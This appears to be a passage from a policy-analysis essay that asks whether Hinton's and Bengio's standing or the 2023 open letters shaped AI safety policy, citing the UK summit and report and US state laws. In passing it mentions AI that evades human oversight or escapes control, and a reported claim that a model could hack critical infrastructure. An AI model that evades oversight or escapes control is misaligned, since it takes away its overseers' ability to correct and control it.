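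- **Malfunctions:** unsafe products, bias and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on jobs, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright.

The danger that had led Bengio to speak out in 2023 is thus one of about a dozen in the report. The contributors also set out where scientists disagree, and warned that progress in AI might stall or speed up. Because China, France and the United States all had to accept the report, it was never likely to read like Bengio's testimony.

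The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, with input from 100 experts. According to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025, and Britain would keep running the secretariat until the report had a permanent international home. A second full edition came out in February 2026.

### What the report has changed

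Praise for the report is easier to find than decisions that follow from it. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa calls it the first authoritative shared account of AI risks. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) count it among Britain's sources of influence abroad. Both are probably right. Getting American and Chinese nominees onto one panel was an achievement, and officials who write about AI now have a common reference. But neither piece identifies a law, a budget or a company's decision that the report changed.

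The report's first real test, the Paris summit of February 2025, went badly. Officials had timed the full edition to inform the summit, but Britain and the United States both refused to sign the joint statement. About two weeks after the report was published, Britain, which had commissioned it and was paying its secretariat, renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) quoted the government's promise that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Rachovitsa sees the new name as part of a sharp turn away from safety and towards Washington's priorities.

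The government did change direction, but this hurt Hinton's and Bengio's main concern less than other people's. The government had dropped bias and free speech, but the institute continued to examine whether AI could escape control. By Rachovitsa's count, seven other countries had set up similar institutes within about two years. Of the British innovations of 2023, the institute has had a more visible effect than the report, but the two scientists' connection to the institute is much looser.

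Neither party introduced binding rules. Labour promised them in its 2024 manifesto for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and repeated the promise in its first legislative programme after winning the election. It then did not introduce a bill. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing American investment.

The mood changed again in 2026. According to CEPA, the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and within a week it warned publicly that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet. On 12 October the government said it would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI that evades human oversight. "We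 will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This is the closest Britain has come to a binding rule on loss of control, though the government has committed only to considering one. Days earlier, Breese had described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

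Ministers did not credit the warnings of 2023 for any of this. In his speech that day, Narayan explained the urgency by saying that in recent weeks the public had heard "extraordinary predictions from both companies and employees" at the forefront of AI (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that he wanted a G20 agreement in 2027. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute had advised that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. The institute's directors had also written to Burnham the day before (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister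 Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Henry de Zoete, one of the two signatories, had originally brought the companies' warnings to Sunak's government.

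## Did the scientists' standing matter more than the letters?

The evidence is too thin to say whether the letters or the scientists' standing did more to win attention. In 2023 the leaders of Britain, the European Commission and the United Nations all drew on the extinction statement in speeches without naming Hinton or Bengio, which suggests the letters mattered more. But the leaders also stressed that experts had given the warning, and the people collecting signatures had used the two scientists' names to recruit those experts. Both seem to have had less influence on binding rules than what the AI companies would accept.

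The two explanations do predict different things:

| | If the letters mattered more | If the scientists' standing mattered more |
|---|---|---|
| Whom officials cite | The text of a letter, or its many signatories | Hinton or Bengio by name, or their prizes |
| When officials act | Soon after the letters of March and May 2023 | Soon after Hinton's resignation, and more readily once he has a Nobel Prize |
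| What officials adopt | The letters' demands, above all a pause | What the two men recommend, even when other experts disagree |

The measures officials adopted are the hardest of these to use as a test, because Bengio and the pause letter's other signatories wanted many of the same things, including outside audits. The letter's most distinctive demand was the pause, which Blumenthal dismissed at the July hearing and no government imposed that year. The extinction statement proposed no measures.

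### The speeches at the UN and in the EU

On 12 June 2023, thirteen days after the Center for AI Safety published the statement, UN secretary-general António Guterres told the press that the alarm bells over generative AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it" (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, Guterres, 2023). He added that these "scientists and experts" had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. Sunak made his remark about "the very pioneers of AI" on the same day. On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement in full to the European Parliament and credited it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (von der Leyen, 2023).

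Both leaders cited a statement and its many signatories, as the letters explanation predicts. They also both told their listeners who the signatories were, and it is hard to imagine either of them quoting the same sentence from 350 unknown people. So standing mattered, but it was the standing of a group. The group included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and "developers" describes them at least as well as it describes two professors. The two speeches might have been the same without Hinton and Bengio on the list.

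The leaders used the warning in quite different ways. Guterres said that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing, and spent most of his remarks on hate and disinformation online. Von der Leyen used the statement to introduce the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had already proposed, and to suggest a global panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, six weeks before Sunak did. Because the signatories had asked for nothing specific, any leader could quote them in support of an existing plan. That probably helps explain why these leaders quoted the extinction statement and not the pause letter.

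### How the organisers collected signatures

In late May 2023, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, to ask him to sign the extinction statement. The subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Tegmark wrote that the aim was to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks", according to *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), an investigation for the Canadian news site The Logic.

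This is the best evidence that nobody can fully separate the effect of the scientists' standing from that of the letters. The statement carried weight because hundreds of experts had signed it, and some of them had received an invitation that opened with Hinton's and Bengio's names. Richard Sutton, another Canadian AI pioneer, told Brownell that Bengio had personally asked him to sign the pause letter.

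Hinton's and Bengio's names did not persuade everyone. Sutton refused to sign and said he was "extremely disappointed" in both men. Brena had signed the pause letter because he worried about jobs and about companies taking people's data, but he did not sign the second statement. He thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little basis in science and found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19. Brownell does not say how many people signed because of the subject line.

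### California's governor says no

In 2024 Hinton and Bengio endorsed California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), written by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them.

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (7 August 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licence, let companies assess their own risks, and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill was therefore much weaker than what Bengio had asked the US Senate for a year earlier. Bengio and Hinton both signed as Turing Award winners. In September Hinton also signed a second letter with employees of the leading AI companies (Axios, *Employees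 at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024).

Other eminent researchers opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom journalists call the "godmother of AI", came out against it, and Bengio (2024) replied to her in Fortune, expressing "enormous respect" for her work. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists LeCun, Meta, Google and the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi among the opponents. OpenAI also opposed it. House Science Committee Democrats published a letter to the speaker of the state assembly that disputed the science behind the bill, citing research that questions whether language models develop sudden new abilities.

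Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with the bill's supporters that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous as expensive ones, and that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He named no scientist in the message, but in a separate statement he said he was working with Li and others on an alternative, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

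Newsom's veto counts against both explanations, at least for binding rules. The scientists had used both their prizes and their letters, and he rejected the bill even though he accepted that the danger was real. Li had no Turing Award, so he was not simply deferring to the most decorated expert. This suggests that when eminent scientists disagree, a politician can choose one whose advice is easier to follow.

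### After the Nobel Prize

Nine days after the veto, Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks. The prize should have made Hinton more persuasive if standing was what moved governments, but the United States and Britain turned away from safety within about four months. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump ordered federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The Paris summit and the renaming of Britain's institute followed in February.

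Trump's election explains much of this, and it would be unfair to expect any prize to outweigh it. The prize may still have helped Hinton get attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls him "the Nobel-winning 'godfather of AI'" and quotes his estimate of the odds of extinction before any other in support of a younger researcher. But no decision by the British or American government in those months went Hinton's way.

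### The state laws that passed

On 29 September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed a different bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, gives them a way to report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who report dangers. Bengio, Hinton and their co-signatories had specifically praised whistleblower protection in their 2024 letter, so at least one measure they wanted became law.

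Newsom credited people other than Hinton and Bengio for SB 53. He cited a report he had commissioned from a group of academics in the Office of the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), which also quotes the group's three leaders, including Li. The group had recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections in June. KQED gave a less flattering explanation in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

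New York's RAISE Act is better evidence that the scientists' standing mattered. Hinton and Bengio had both championed it, according to *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, a news report from the week the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump issued an executive order meant to curb such state laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office, funded by developers, will enforce the law.

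In the New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors quoted the International AI Safety Report on hacking, biological attacks and "society losing control over general-purpose AI". This is the clearest link between Bengio's report and a binding rule, but it is weak because the release came out after the signing, and the sponsors credited "a panel of expert advisors from 30 countries" without mentioning Bengio.

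Illinois followed in July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the state's law mirrors the other two and applies to the largest models, those that bring in more than $500 million a year. The law also requires independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Such audits were among the demands made in 2023. Governor JB Pritzker gave a different reason for the law, saying that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act.

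The outcomes in California and New York match the companies' positions better than the scientists' support. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed, while SB 53 passed in a form that suited the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the RAISE Act once Hochul had signed it, according to IAPP, although its sponsors say technology lobbyists and investors had spent millions trying to defeat or weaken it. Three bills are too few to support a general conclusion. Hinton and Bengio may deserve some indirect credit for SB 53, since Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats, and his veto led to the working group behind SB 53.

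### A warning from someone less famous

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had far less standing than Hinton, but *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw the post within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

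This counts against the view that prizes are decisive, and also against the view that the letters were, since Coxon was one person writing one post. Lichtenberg credits the timing. Americans had turned against data centres that spring, and in one recent poll 64% said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Hinton had no such backlash to draw on in 2023. Lichtenberg goes too far, though, in saying that his warning had to succeed "entirely on its own persuasive merits", because the pause letter and the alarm over ChatGPT had already made people more receptive to it.

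The comparison has other problems. Views do not measure political support. Sanders had also announced his bill to ban superintelligence the week before Coxon resigned. And better-known people joined in almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported support from Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential early paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei.

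Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Bengio and Hinton were harder to accuse of a commercial motive, and their independence may have mattered more to politicians than their prizes.

### Objections to crediting the scientists

The Turing Award got Hinton, Bengio and LeCun a hearing, but it did not determine which of them a government would believe. If the award makes a warning credible, it should also have made LeCun's dismissal of that warning credible. In Britain, his dissent did not stop the summit or Bengio's appointment, perhaps because officials could discount the opinion of a Meta employee. In California, where Li and others shared his opposition to the bill, the dissenters won.

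Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her in 2021, objected that Hinton had passed over the harms AI was already doing. Brownell reports that other former colleagues angrily asked why Hinton had kept quiet when Google's ethics researchers lost their jobs after writing about harm to marginalised people. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, critics of the extinction statement similarly pointed to biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data.

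The complaint about Hinton's silence seems fair, but it concerns his record, not whether governments listened to him. California's record does not support the worry that talk of extinction would crowd out everything else. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks". Guterres also moved from extinction to present harms within a few sentences.

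Brownell raises a different possibility, that rich donors built the movement and the scientists were its public face. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety had both taken money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate and other parts of government. Most of the organisations behind the Bletchley summit had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and has made AI risk a priority. Bengio replied that he belonged to neither institute and did not consider himself an effective altruist. The Future of Life Institute said it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020.

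Money surely helped, since somebody had to draft the letters, send the emails and brief the senators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the movement's spending over a decade at hundreds of millions of dollars. But donors had been paying for this work for years before 2023 without getting a prime minister to talk about extinction, and Tegmark's subject line suggests that the organisers thought they also needed famous names. Funded groups have also lost, as when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety had backed.

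Some critics suspect the companies' motives. Amir Hajian, of the Toronto start-up Arteria AI, told Brownell that strict safety rules would protect the largest firms because smaller ones could not afford to comply. This may explain why chief executives were happy to sign a sentence about extinction, but not why OpenAI, Google and Meta then opposed a bill that applied only to the most expensive models. The companies' behaviour makes more sense if they welcomed attention and light rules but resisted strict ones.

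### Experiments on who delivers the warning

Researchers could partly settle this by giving people the same warning from different messengers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) came fairly close in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans a short positive or negative text on AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read nothing.

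Participants then rated AI's environmental impact on a scale from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The positive text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. The source clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

That result weakens the standing explanation but doesn't rule it out. The scientist in the experiment wasn't famous, and the news version reported scientists' findings, so both groups were in a sense hearing from scientists. The experiment was also about energy use, and its participants were members of the public rather than government officials.

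In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2024) and a think tank sent one of six emails, chosen at random, to each of about 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of a man after a facial recognition error, and others offered expert information with fact sheets. Legislators who got a story were 30 percent more likely to click or to sign up for a webinar than those who got only a description of the think tank, and expert information worked about equally well. This suggests that legislators don't respond more to facts than to stories, but the think tank sent every email, so the study didn't test whether they respond more to famous scientists.

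In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of four passages, including one by Stuart Russell and a news article that did not discuss extinction. The passages differed in both author and text, so nobody can tell which of these a reader was responding to.

None of these experiments tested whether an eminent scientist's warning moves policymakers more than the same warning from someone else. Researchers could adapt Schiff and Schiff's method to test this by sending legislators the same email about losing control of AI, with Hinton's signature on half the copies and an unknown researcher's on the rest.
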